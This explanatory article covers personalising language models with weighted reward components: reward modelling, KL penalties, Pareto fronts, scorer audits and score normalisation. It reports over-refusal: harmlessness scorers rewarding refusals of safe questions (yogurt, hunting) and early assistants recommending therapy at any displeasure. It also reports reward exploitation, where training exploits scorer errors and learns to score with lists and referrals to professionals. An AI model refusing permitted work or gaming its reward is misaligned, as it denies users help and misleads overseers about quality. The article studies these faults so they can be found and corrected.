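# Personalising a language model with weighted reward components

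## Reward components and user weights

Weighted reward components are a way to adapt a language model to users who want different things from it. Developers usually finish training a model by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce replies that score well. Ordinarily, a single score represents what people in general prefer. The weighted method scores qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour separately, then adds the scores using weights that differ from user to user. Someone who wants thorough answers and someone who wants jokes can then share the same scorers with different weights.

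### Learning a score from choices

Researchers call the scorer a reward model. It is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a number r(x, y). People rarely supply such numbers themselves. They see a prompt with two replies and pick one, and training has to turn many such picks into a scale. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that one item beats another:

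P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the lead that y₁ has over y₂. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the recorded picks become as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximises the sum over all comparisons of

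log σ(r(x, y_picked) − r(x, y_rejected)).

A pair lowers this sum sharply if the network ranks it wrongly by a wide margin, but barely affects it if the network ranks it correctly by a wide margin. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change any probability, and the scale has no natural zero.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a large early example from the AI company Anthropic. Their core data contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, all from paid crowdworkers. They also checked whether the reward models' predicted percentages matched people's actual choices. The predictions matched very well for a model trained only on helpfulness data, but were slightly underconfident for one trained on both kinds.

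### Training against the score

Once a reward model exists, the language model writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (most often one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers do not usually let the score rise without restraint. They keep a copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and charge a penalty for straying from it. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is to maximise

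E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the replies that π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between the two models: it is the average, over the same replies, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the price of each unit of distance.

The penalty is needed because a reward model predicts people's preferences imperfectly, and training will exploit its errors. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons into halves and fitting a separate reward model to each. They trained a language model against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. It is less clear how strong the penalty should be. Bai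 and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used 0.2, but with different reward models, whose scores may not be on the same scale.

For a given prompt, the objective has an exact solution if the model is flexible enough to reach it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

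where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. So the ideal result of training is the reference model with its own replies reweighted. A small β concentrates the probability on the top scorers and a large β keeps the model close to where it began.

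### Several components and one set of weights

Suppose now that there are M reward models, or one reward model with M outputs, each standing for a single quality. Each is a component. A reply then receives a reward vector, r = (r₁, ..., r_M), and a user has a matching list of weights, w = (w₁, ..., w_M). The weights are normally non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such lists is the weight simplex: a line segment for two components, a triangle for three, with each corner giving all the weight to one component. The weighted reward is

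w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ... + w_M r_M,

and it takes the place of r(x, y) in the penalised objective.

For example, three replies to the same prompt could have these scores for helpful, harmless and humorous, in that order: A (2.0, 0.5, 0.0), B (1.0, 1.5, 0.5) and C (0.5, 0.5, 2.0). Three users weight these components as follows.

| Weights | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
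| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.40 + 0.10 + 0.00 = 1.50 | 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.65 | A |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.00 = 0.75 | 0.20 + 1.05 + 0.05 = 1.30 | 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.65 | B |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.00 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.80 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.40 | C |

The scores are the same in every row. A trained model can return any of the replies, not only the one with the highest weighted total. If the reference model gives these three replies equal probability and no others are possible, the solution above with β = 1 and the first user's weights gives A 48 percent of the time, B 31 percent and C 21 percent. With β = 0.2, the share of A rises to 89 percent. Two systems with the same components and weights can therefore feel quite different to the same user because their developers chose different penalties.

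Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalized Soups* that giving every user the same weights reduces the scheme to ordinary training on a single score. They add that a general-purpose reward may already be a hidden sum of qualities that annotators tend to like. Such a sum cannot accommodate users who want opposite things, for instance when one wants brevity and another wants every detail.

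### The Pareto front

A fourth reply, D, with scores (0.9, 1.0, 0.4) would be worse than B on all three components, so no weights on the simplex could make it the winner. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each has the top score on some component. Options that no other option dominates are Pareto-optimal, and their scores form the Pareto front, where no component can rise without another falling.

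In research on language models, the options are usually whole models, each represented by its average score on each component over many prompts. Ignoring the penalty, a model that maximises a weighted reward with every weight above zero must lie on the front, since any model that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. This argument does not hold if a weight is zero. Under weights (1, 0, 0), for example, a reply with scores (2.0, 0.3, 0.0) ties with A, although A is safer and no less helpful or humorous.

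Nobody can observe the true Pareto front of a language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) note in *Rewarded soups* that a better starting model, better data or a better algorithm could push the front outward, so they define it relative to a given training procedure. A published front is the best that someone has reached so far with a given set-up.

### Where the idea came from

Most of these methods come from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several rewards at once and which Lee and colleagues trace back to work on decision processes in 1982. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue for starting from the user's utility, the function that combines several outcomes into one judgement of how good they are together, rather than following the field's older practice of treating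 the whole Pareto front as the answer. What is known about the utility function then determines which solutions are worth computing. If it is a weighted sum, these are the solutions that are best under some set of weights, known as the convex coverage set.

The same literature separated learning possible solutions from choosing among them. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) describes a first phase that produces a set of possibly optimal solutions and a second that finds the one a particular user prefers. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), Yang, Sun and Narasimhan trained agents for the entire space of linear preferences before anyone had specified the weights, then tested how well the agents adapted to weights they had not encountered.

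Bai and colleagues reported that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in language models. A reward model trained only on comparisons for one of these goals did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. The conflict also affected behaviour, and some of their early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Part of that conflict came from how Bai and colleagues collected their data. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies. The data therefore showed what to avoid but very little about how to answer a dangerous question well, and a flat refusal was enough for a high score. The conflict also depended on model size. When they raised the weight of the harmlessness data in training from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in their smallest reward model and by 1.5 percent in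 their largest.

Later measurements still show strong opposition between harmlessness and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues used a scorer for each quality to rank pairs of replies from a model optimised for neither. The two scorers ranked only 26 percent of the pairs in the same order, whereas unrelated scorers would agree on about half. Scorers for humour and helpfulness agreed on 36 to 38 percent, depending on the prompts. However, the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers were trained on the comparisons that Bai's team collected, so their disagreement is not independent evidence that people see the two qualities as conflicting to that degree.

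In 2023, two groups proposed setting the trade-off between rewards after training. Rame and colleagues argued that fixing it beforehand leaves the decision to engineers and hides it from everyone else. Their method, rewarded soups, blends the parameters of models each trained on one reward. Jang and colleagues let the user choose. They defined two opposed preferences on each of three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style), such as an answer for a schoolchild or one for a doctoral student, and had simulated users combine one preference from each dimension.

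### One training run per weight vector

The obvious way to serve many users is to train a separate language model for each list of weights, using the reward weighted by that list. This requires no new theory or special architecture. Each model is trained for a single trade-off, so researchers use this method as the baseline for methods that need less compute.

The drawback of training a separate model for each set of weights is the number of runs. Lee and colleagues covered two components in steps of 0.1, from (0.0, 1.0) to (1.0, 0.0), which takes eleven runs. On a model with seven billion parameters, these used 101.94 GPU hours, or a little over nine per run. The same spacing needs 66 runs for three components and 286 for four, or about 610 and 2,650 GPU hours if each run takes as long. The developer must then store and serve every result. Lee and colleagues trained small add-on sets of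 parameters instead of the full network, which reduces storage but not the number of runs.

A coarser grid costs less to train but serves users who fall between its points less well. Rame and colleagues warn that a small change in preference can call for a very different solution, so the nearest available model may be a poor substitute. With continuous weights, no finite number of runs covers everyone. Even when preferences are yes-or-no choices, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Three dimensions with two options each make eight combinations, as in the study by Jang and colleagues, while ten make 1,024 from only 20 separate preferences. Adding a new component means training every existing combination again with that component included.

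### Stated and inferred weights

All of this requires knowing a user's weights, and one way to get them is to ask. Lee and colleagues' model takes them as percentages at the start of the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), while Jang and colleagues envisaged users stating their preferences in words. Asking takes little effort and leaves the user in control. But it also assumes that people can translate their taste into numbers whose effect depends on the scorers, and few users will know how a harmlessness weight of 0.7 changes a reply.

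The alternative is to infer the weights from choices, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) do in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They insert the weighted reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and find the weights that best explain one person's choices. They also drop the restriction to the simplex, so weights can be negative. A single choice carries little information about the weights, because people often pick the response they score lower. The first user in the example scores A at 1.50 and B at 1.05, and with a lead of 0.45 this user will still pick B about 39 percent of the time.

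User weights are meaningful only if the reward components are, so the developer first chooses the components and checks what they measure. The developer then puts the component scores on one scale and decides how to combine them. To serve many sets of weights without a separate training run for each, the developer either merges models trained on single components or trains one model that takes the weights as an input. The developer then tests whether the resulting model follows the weights. It is worth finding a particular user's weights, and checking that they are real and stable, only after this test. Every step raises the question of whose preferences count and who sets the limits on what a user may ask for, because people choose the components and train them on other people's judgements.

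## Choosing the components and checking what they measure

Choosing a component means choosing a reward model to score it. Lee and colleagues define each quality in their experiments by its reward model, so a user who asks for more humour gets more of whatever the humour model rewards. That may not be what the user finds funny, so the developer has to check what the model rewards before training starts.

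A quality deserves its own component if users want different amounts of it and a scorer can measure it. Level of detail is a good candidate, because some readers want every step and others want two lines. Factual accuracy is a poor candidate, because hardly anybody wants less of it and every reply should be accurate whatever the user's weights. A candidate should also differ from the components already chosen. If two scorers rank replies the same way, the second gives the user no extra control.

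Researchers often start from existing scorers. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, tested 14 objectives and paired each with a commonly used open-source reward model. Sharing scorers makes methods easier to compare, but any fault in a shared scorer affects every result that depends on it.

### The shared scorers

Three public scorers, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, recur in this research. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) took them from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and used them to train a language model for harmlessness against helpfulness, for humour against helpfulness, and for all three together. Lee and colleagues used the same three scorers in 2026.

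The helpfulness and harmlessness scorers are versions of GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model with about 0.8 billion parameters. Their developers trained them on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, the public release of the comparisons that Bai's team collected. Hugging Face's *gpt2 large helpful reward model* reports a test accuracy of 72.6 percent, and Hugging Face's *gpt2 large harmless reward model* reports 73.7 percent. Accuracy here is how often the scorer gives the higher number to the reply that the crowdworker picked, and guessing would get 50 percent. No scorer could reach 100 percent, because people's choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the two replies in every pair differed by exactly 1 in true reward, even a perfect scorer would be right only 73 percent of the time.

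The humour scorer is a classifier that separates jokes from other text. According to Hugging Face's *humor-no-humor*, its developer started from DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained it on a joke/no-joke dataset that the documentation does not name. The training log lists 1,677 steps of 16 texts per pass, or about 27,000 texts. The documentation gives an F1 score of 0.954 instead of an accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of texts labelled as jokes that are jokes and the share of real jokes that the classifier finds. Telling a joke from a non-joke takes much less judgement than predicting which of two replies a person liked, so the score does not show that this classifier is better than the scorer with 73 percent accuracy. The documentation also does not indicate that the texts were replies to users.

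Lee and colleagues use the classifier's logit for the humorous class as the reward. This logit is the raw number that the classifier would otherwise convert into a probability.

### What the scores reward

Lee and colleagues say that the humour score favours brief, casual replies over long expository ones. Their model's instructions also define humour as keeping it brief and casual, asking quick clarifying questions or adding playful asides. Such a scorer could rate a two-line reply with no joke above a long, funny one. A developer can look for a better scorer or keep this one and call the component "brief and casual". Renaming it is easy, and users do disagree about brevity.

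The harmlessness scorer has a more serious fault. When Lee and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF prompts and gave harmlessness most of the weight, the models refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The scorer rewarded these refusals, although a second harmlessness scorer not used in training penalised them. The problem affected every method they compared, so it came from the scorer rather than from how any one method used it.

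Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails, their other set of assistant prompts, free of this problem because its prompts are genuinely harmful and refusal is the correct response. One of their examples makes this doubtful. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refuses a prompt asking which animals a person can hunt for fun. With equal weights, it lists deer, turkey and other game and adds a reminder about licences and local laws, which seems a safe reply.

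Evidence from other networks suggests that the training data is the cause. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, a third on the helpful part, a third on the harmless part and a third on both. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a family of small language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each combination of model and data three times from different random seeds. They tested the reward models on public benchmarks, including sets of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each kind of reward model gave the better reply the higher score, where chance is 50%.

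| Test pairs | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe question that sounds alarming: an answer should beat a refusal | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| Harmful question: a refusal should win | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| Dangerous request: a refusal should win | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary instruction: the stronger model's reply should win | 15.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| Instruction with a tempting wrong reply: the right reply should win | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |

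On safe questions that sound alarming, the harmless-only models scored the refusal higher about 94 percent of the time. Yet on unseen comparisons from HH-RLHF, the same kind of model was right 70 to 74 percent of the time, much like the public scorer. This kind of accuracy figure cannot reveal the fault, because the test comparisons come from the same source as the training data, where a refusal was rarely the wrong choice. The helpful-only models made the opposite error, almost never scoring the refusal higher on dangerous requests.

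The harmless-only models beat the helpful-only models on the last row, perhaps simply because they penalise whatever looks helpful, which is correct only when the attractive reply is a trap. A scorer that reversed every choice of the helpful-only models would get 76.5 percent on that row, slightly more than the harmless-only models did. On ordinary instructions it would get 4 percent, and the harmless-only models got only 16. This explanation is simpler than Tanwar and Atanasova's conclusion that harmlessness training makes a scorer more robust against replies that are only superficially helpful.

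### Measuring conflict before training

One measure of how far two components conflict is agreement, the share of reply pairs that both scorers put in the same order. Another is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score by its rank and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For n replies without ties it is

1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a reply's two ranks.

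The four replies from the earlier example rank A, B, D, C on helpfulness and C, B, D, A on humour. Of the six pairs, only B and D come in the same order on both lists, so agreement is 17 percent. The rank differences are 3 for A, 3 for C and 0 for the others, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6 · 18 / 60 = −0.8.

The table adds Lee and colleagues' rank correlations to their agreement figures. It also covers summaries of Reddit posts, for which they used two summary-quality scorers and a faithfulness scorer, which penalises content the post does not support.

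| Components | Prompts | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% | −0.19 |
| Summary quality (second scorer) and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.8% | −0.19 |

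An agreement rate of 26 percent means that the more helpful reply is the less harmless one in about three pairs out of four. Raising one score will usually lower the other, so the choice of weights matters a lot. Humour and helpfulness conflict less often, though still in more than three pairs out of five, so a model is more likely to find replies that do well on both.

At 44 percent agreement, the two scores are close to unrelated, so there is little trade-off between them. If two scores are independent, about 4 replies in 100 are in the top fifth on both. Training can make such replies more common without sacrificing either quality, and then every user gets much the same model whatever the weights. Weights are also pointless when agreement is near 100 percent, because both scorers would choose the same replies.

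These figures do not predict exactly how much the weights will affect the model's output. With the second summary scorer, Lee and colleagues' model wrote nearly identical summaries for all weights, and even separate models trained for each set of weights differed only slightly. With the first summary scorer, agreement was almost the same, but their model produced a range of trade-offs, although many were worse on both components than another trade-off in the range. Agreement reflects only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. It also describes replies from before training, and training may lead to replies that were rare beforehand.

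A low figure can also come from a faulty scorer. A harmlessness scorer that rewards refusing the yogurt question will disagree with any reasonable helpfulness scorer, so a better harmlessness scorer might remove some of the measured conflict.

### The cost of one score for two goals

A developer could train one scorer on both kinds of comparison instead of keeping two that disagree this much. Tanwar and Atanasova trained mixed models, each with a single output, on the helpful and harmless data together. In all six networks, the mixed model was less accurate on unseen HH-RLHF comparisons than either specialist was on its own part of the data. The gap to the weaker specialist ranged from 0.6 percentage points in the largest SmolLM2 to 5.9 in the smallest.

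The small loss in the largest network fits the earlier finding by Bai's team that the two goals interfere less in larger reward models. But size does not explain all the differences in loss. GPT-2 large lost 4.4 points, about as much as GPT-2 small, although its results varied widely between runs. None of the networks had more than 1.7 billion parameters, so the loss could be even smaller in a much larger reward model.

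Tanwar and Atanasova also report behavioural retention, which is the share of test items the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 57 percent for helpfulness tests and 62 percent for harmlessness tests. These figures make the loss look larger than it is. When two specialists make opposite choices, one of them is always right, so together they get credit for nearly every item. No single scorer could match that, and a developer would not know in advance which specialist to trust. The direct comparison of accuracies is a fairer measure of the loss.

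They then looked for the cause inside the networks by identifying the neurons, or individual units, that were most active in each specialist on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness specialists shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30 percent in random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

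Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons had the same function for both goals by copying the neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored each test +1 if the two specialists' activity moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if it moved accuracy in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tests, which suggests that the two goals compete for these neurons. It was −0.04 on helpfulness tests, too close to zero to support the same conclusion.

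A mixed scorer fixes the balance between the two goals during its own training, so the user has no separate weights to change for personalisation. Making the scorer more accurate would not remove this drawback.

### Separate scorers or one with several outputs

A multi-output reward model avoids this drawback because a single network scores each quality separately. ArmoRM, built in 2024 on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, is a well-known example. Datasets such as HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 suit this design because annotators rate each reply on several attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

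Rating the same replies on every attribute makes the components easier to compare than in HH-RLHF, where the helpful and harmless comparisons come from different conversations. The two GPT-2 scorers learned from different kinds of prompt as well as different judgements, and their scores reflect both. When scorers learn from ratings of the same replies, a difference between their scores is more likely to reflect a difference between the qualities being rated. However, the data must cover every component. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *RMB* that HelpSteer2 does not include harmlessness, so a developer who needs that component has to add other data, and the scorers again learn from different conversations.

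Zhou and colleagues tested reward models on more than 18,000 pairs of replies, covering 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. ArmoRM, which has several outputs, ordered 78.7 percent of the helpfulness pairs correctly but only 66.3 percent of the harmlessness pairs. Eurus-RM-7B, which returns one score, had nearly the same gap (81.8 and 69.3 percent), while Starling-RM-34B did slightly better on harmlessness (79.5 percent) than on helpfulness (77.4 percent). The number of outputs is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of ArmoRM's gap.

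In a harder test, each reward model had to rank the best reply above several worse ones, and ArmoRM's results fell to 63.6 percent for helpfulness and 49.7 percent for harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues found that this test predicted how useful a reward model was for selecting replies better than comparing pairs did. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and human annotators agreed with them on 75 to 78 percent of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark also used one overall score per reply, so it cannot show whether ArmoRM's individual outputs are good enough to serve as components.

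Tanwar and Atanasova's results do not settle the choice either, because their mixed models had one output. A network with two outputs can score a refusal high for harmlessness and low for helpfulness, while a network with one output has to give a single score for both. The two outputs would still share most of the network, though, and competition for shared neurons is a reason to expect some interference. A developer can check by training both designs on the same data and comparing their accuracy on each component.

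Separate scorers are the safer default. A developer who discovers something like the yogurt fault can replace one scorer without changing the others, and a scorer with 0.8 billion parameters adds little to the compute needed to train a language model with seven billion. A multi-output model makes more sense for a team that can collect its own ratings of the same replies on every component.

### Checks before training

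The quickest check is a set of probe prompts, each with two replies that a person can easily rank. The pairs should distinguish the intended quality from anything else the scorer might be rewarding instead.

| Component | Should score higher | Should score lower | Likely fault if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | A correct answer to a safe question | A polite refusal of the same question | Rewards refusing |
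| Harmlessness | A refusal of a dangerous request, with safe advice | Clear instructions for carrying it out | Misses the harm |
| Helpfulness | A short, correct answer | A long, polished answer to a slightly different question | Rewards apparent thoroughness |
| Humour | A long, funny story | A short, casual reply without a joke | Rewards brevity |
| Humour | A joke about the user's question | An unrelated joke | Ignores the prompt |

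Fifty pairs for each row are enough to expose a large fault, because the standard error is then at most about 7 percentage points. With 250 pairs it falls to about 3. The developer should also give the scorer input in the format it was trained on, because a different format could produce misleading scores. According to the documentation for both GPT-2 scorers, users should follow the HH-RLHF format.

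The developer also checks how strongly each score depends on length. They sample several replies to each prompt, compute the rank correlation between score and word count within each prompt, and average the results. They compare replies within prompts because some questions need longer answers than others. A positive correlation is not necessarily a fault, since a more detailed reply needs more words. To test for this, the developer can pad a reply with repetition and score it again. If the score rises, the scorer is rewarding length itself rather than detail.

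Length can also create a conflict between two components. If ρ₁₂ is the correlation between their scores, and ρ₁L and ρ₂L are their correlations with length, the correlation that remains after accounting for length is

(ρ₁₂ − ρ₁L · ρ₂L) / √((1 − ρ₁L²)(1 − ρ₂L²)).

Humour and helpfulness scores had a correlation of −0.43 on BeaverTails. Suppose humour had a correlation of −0.6 with reply length, and helpfulness had a correlation of +0.6. Controlling for length would then reduce the correlation between humour and helpfulness to (−0.43 + 0.36) / 0.64, or about −0.11. A user choosing between the two would mostly be choosing between short and long replies, and a single length setting would offer that choice more clearly.

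Finally, each component needs a second scorer trained on different data, because two scorers trained on HH-RLHF are likely to share its faults. Both should rate the same replies, and their agreement should be well above 50 percent. The second scorer must measure the same quality as the first, and such a scorer can be hard to find. Hugging Face's *humor roberta large*, for example, describes a model trained on about 339,000 Reddit jokes to predict how many upvotes each received. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with the actual votes. It learned how popular a joke is compared with other jokes, whereas the shared humour classifier learned whether a text is a joke. The two could disagree about a reply without either being wrong, so the developer should have people read the replies on which the scorers differ most before deciding which one to trust.

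## Putting the scores on one scale and choosing a combination rule

Weights of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for humour give the two equal influence only if their scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose that, among replies to the same prompt, the standard deviation is 2.0 for helpfulness scores and 0.5 for humour scores. After weighting, the standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.25, so helpfulness has four times as much influence. To give both the same influence, the developer would have to set the weights to 0.2 and 0.8.

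The user may even get the opposite of what they asked for. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and the correlation between the two scores ρ, the correlation between humour (component 2) and the weighted total is

(w₂s₂ + ρw₁s₁) / √(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + 2ρw₁s₁w₂s₂).

With ρ = −0.43, the rank correlation on BeaverTails, the correlation between the humour score and the weighted total is −0.20. Replies with higher totals therefore tend to have lower humour scores, even though humour has half the weight. If the two component scores had the same standard deviation, the correlation would be +0.53.

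### Why the scales differ

When a component is trained on pairs, its scores for a prompt x may all include an arbitrary constant, C(x), which can differ from prompt to prompt. A reply that scores 3 for humour on one prompt is therefore not necessarily funnier than a reply that scores 1 on another. The constant does not change how a weighted sum ranks replies to the same prompt, because it shifts all their totals equally, but it matters for any rule that compares one component's score with another's or with a fixed limit.

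Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger gap between two replies' scores means a more predictable choice between them. If annotators mostly agree about which reply is safer, the harmlessness scores will be far apart, and if they often disagree about jokes, the humour scores will be close together. But how predictable people's choices are has little to do with how much a particular user cares about humour. The shared humour scorer was not trained on comparisons, so its scores are not in the same unit.

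In one of their methods, Jang and colleagues had a single reward model score each reply three times, each time with an instruction naming a different preference, and used the average score for training. They found that this worked better than using several reward models, and hypothesise that signals from different models are hard to normalise. Another possible explanation is that the single model learned from all the preference data together. The finding does not rule out separate scorers, but it is a reason to put their scores on one scale before adding them.

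### Standardising, known ranges and ranks

The simplest remedy is to standardise each component:

z(x, y) = (r(x, y) − μ(x)) / s.

Here μ(x) is the average score of several replies from the reference model to prompt x, and s is the typical deviation from that average over many prompts. The developer should measure s within prompts, because differences in C(x) between prompts would otherwise inflate it. Keeping s fixed during training keeps the meaning of the weights constant, so one standard deviation of humour is always worth the same amount of helpfulness to a given user.

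If the reference model's replies hardly differ on a component, standardising turns scoring noise into a large reward, because it divides by a tiny s. Standardising also changes the effect of the penalty for straying from the reference model, so the developer has to tune β again. For example, halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. *Plan-R1* (2025), which describes a planner for self-driving cars, warns that rescaling by variance can distort training when the sizes of the rewards encode priorities. In a personalised system the priorities belong in the weights, so the developer usually wants to remove the original sizes.

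Another option is to rescale each score by its minimum and maximum, (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min). *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) scales every reward to roughly 0 to 1 before weighting it. The method trains the model to prefer whichever of two replies has the higher weighted total, and Lee and colleagues point out that without a shared scale the most variable reward would decide the winner. But scores with the same range can still have different spreads. A joke classifier that puts most replies near 0 or 1 could have a standard deviation of 0.4, while a helpfulness scorer that puts most of them near the middle has one of 0.1. The imbalance is then 4 to 1 again, this time in favour of humour. A single extreme reply can also stretch the range and squeeze the other scores together.

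Ranks remove the need to know the range. For a batch of B replies, Lee and colleagues use a soft version,

r̃ⱼ = (1 / (B − 1)) · Σ σ(τ(rⱼ − rᵢ)), summed over every other reply i,

which approaches the share of other replies that reply j beats as τ grows. A true rank ignores the size of the gaps, so a trivial improvement can count as much as a large one. The soft version keeps some information about size, but it also keeps some of the imbalance. For normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.5, τ = 1 reduces the ratio from 4 to 1 to a little over 2 to 1. And if the batch contains replies to different prompts, the arbitrary amounts C(x) affect the ranking.

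Lee and colleagues set τ to 1 and used these ranks only to decide which weights to train on more often. They trained the language model on the raw scores, so their results do not show how well ranks would work as the reward. Replacing the ranks with minimum–maximum scaling made little difference to the results.

### Giving less credit to replies that are already good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a transformation under which further gains count for less once a reply is good enough. They choose a reference score r_ref(x) for each prompt, such as the score of an acceptable reply, and replace the reward with

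u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The score u is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the reply to the reference. Subtracting the reference reward cancels C(x). When r is far below the reference reward, u rises almost one for one with r, but it levels off just under zero when r is far above it.

Suppose one reply would beat the reference 99 percent of the time and another would beat it 99.9 percent of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the ratio of the second reply's probability to the first's by about 10, compared with the reference model. Training on u multiplies that ratio by only 1.01, so the model has less incentive to exploit small differences that the reward model may not be able to judge.

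The transformation also gives the sum a clear meaning. If the judgements are independent for a given reply, the sum is the log-probability that the reply beats the reference on every component, because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. For example, the raw scores of a reply that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness have the same sum as those of a reply with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the transformed sum favours the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8.

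Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models trained on the comparisons from Bai's team. They tried nine weights for the ordinary weighted sum and kept the best results, but the transformed sum still produced more replies that scored above the starting model's median on both qualities. In tests on a single quality, the transformation also reduced two habits that are easy ways to raise scores, writing lists and telling people to consult a professional. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the combined test, so it could share some of the faults of the reward models used in training.

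The results depend on the reference score. On helpfulness, the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw reward, and subtracting the reference alone made no difference. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off before the replies are good. If it is too high, the transformed score is the raw score minus a constant, and the scorer with the larger spread still dominates.

When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. This is risky with a scorer that rewards refusing safe questions, because a good answer about yogurt would score below the reference. In the combined experiments they used the starting model's median harmlessness instead. They added the transformed scores without weights, arguing that weighting them has no clear interpretation, and adjusted the balance by changing the reference scores. Users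 of a personalised system built this way would have to say how good is good enough on each component, which may be harder than saying how much each one matters.

### Normalising within a group of replies

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to each prompt and compares them with one another. If Rⱼ is the weighted total for reply j, its advantage is

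Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the replies in the group. Replies with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative ones less likely. Because GRPO adds the components before dividing, it does not correct a difference in their scales. *MO-GRPO* (2025) contains a proof that the advantage correlates more strongly with components that have higher variance. According to *Two is better than one* (2026), the loss of influence for the less variable component is exactly the ratio of the standard deviations, which is the 4 to 1 in the example.

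Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each component separately before adding them:

Aⱼ = Σₖ wₖ · (rₖⱼ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ).

They then rescale the advantages over the whole batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of components.

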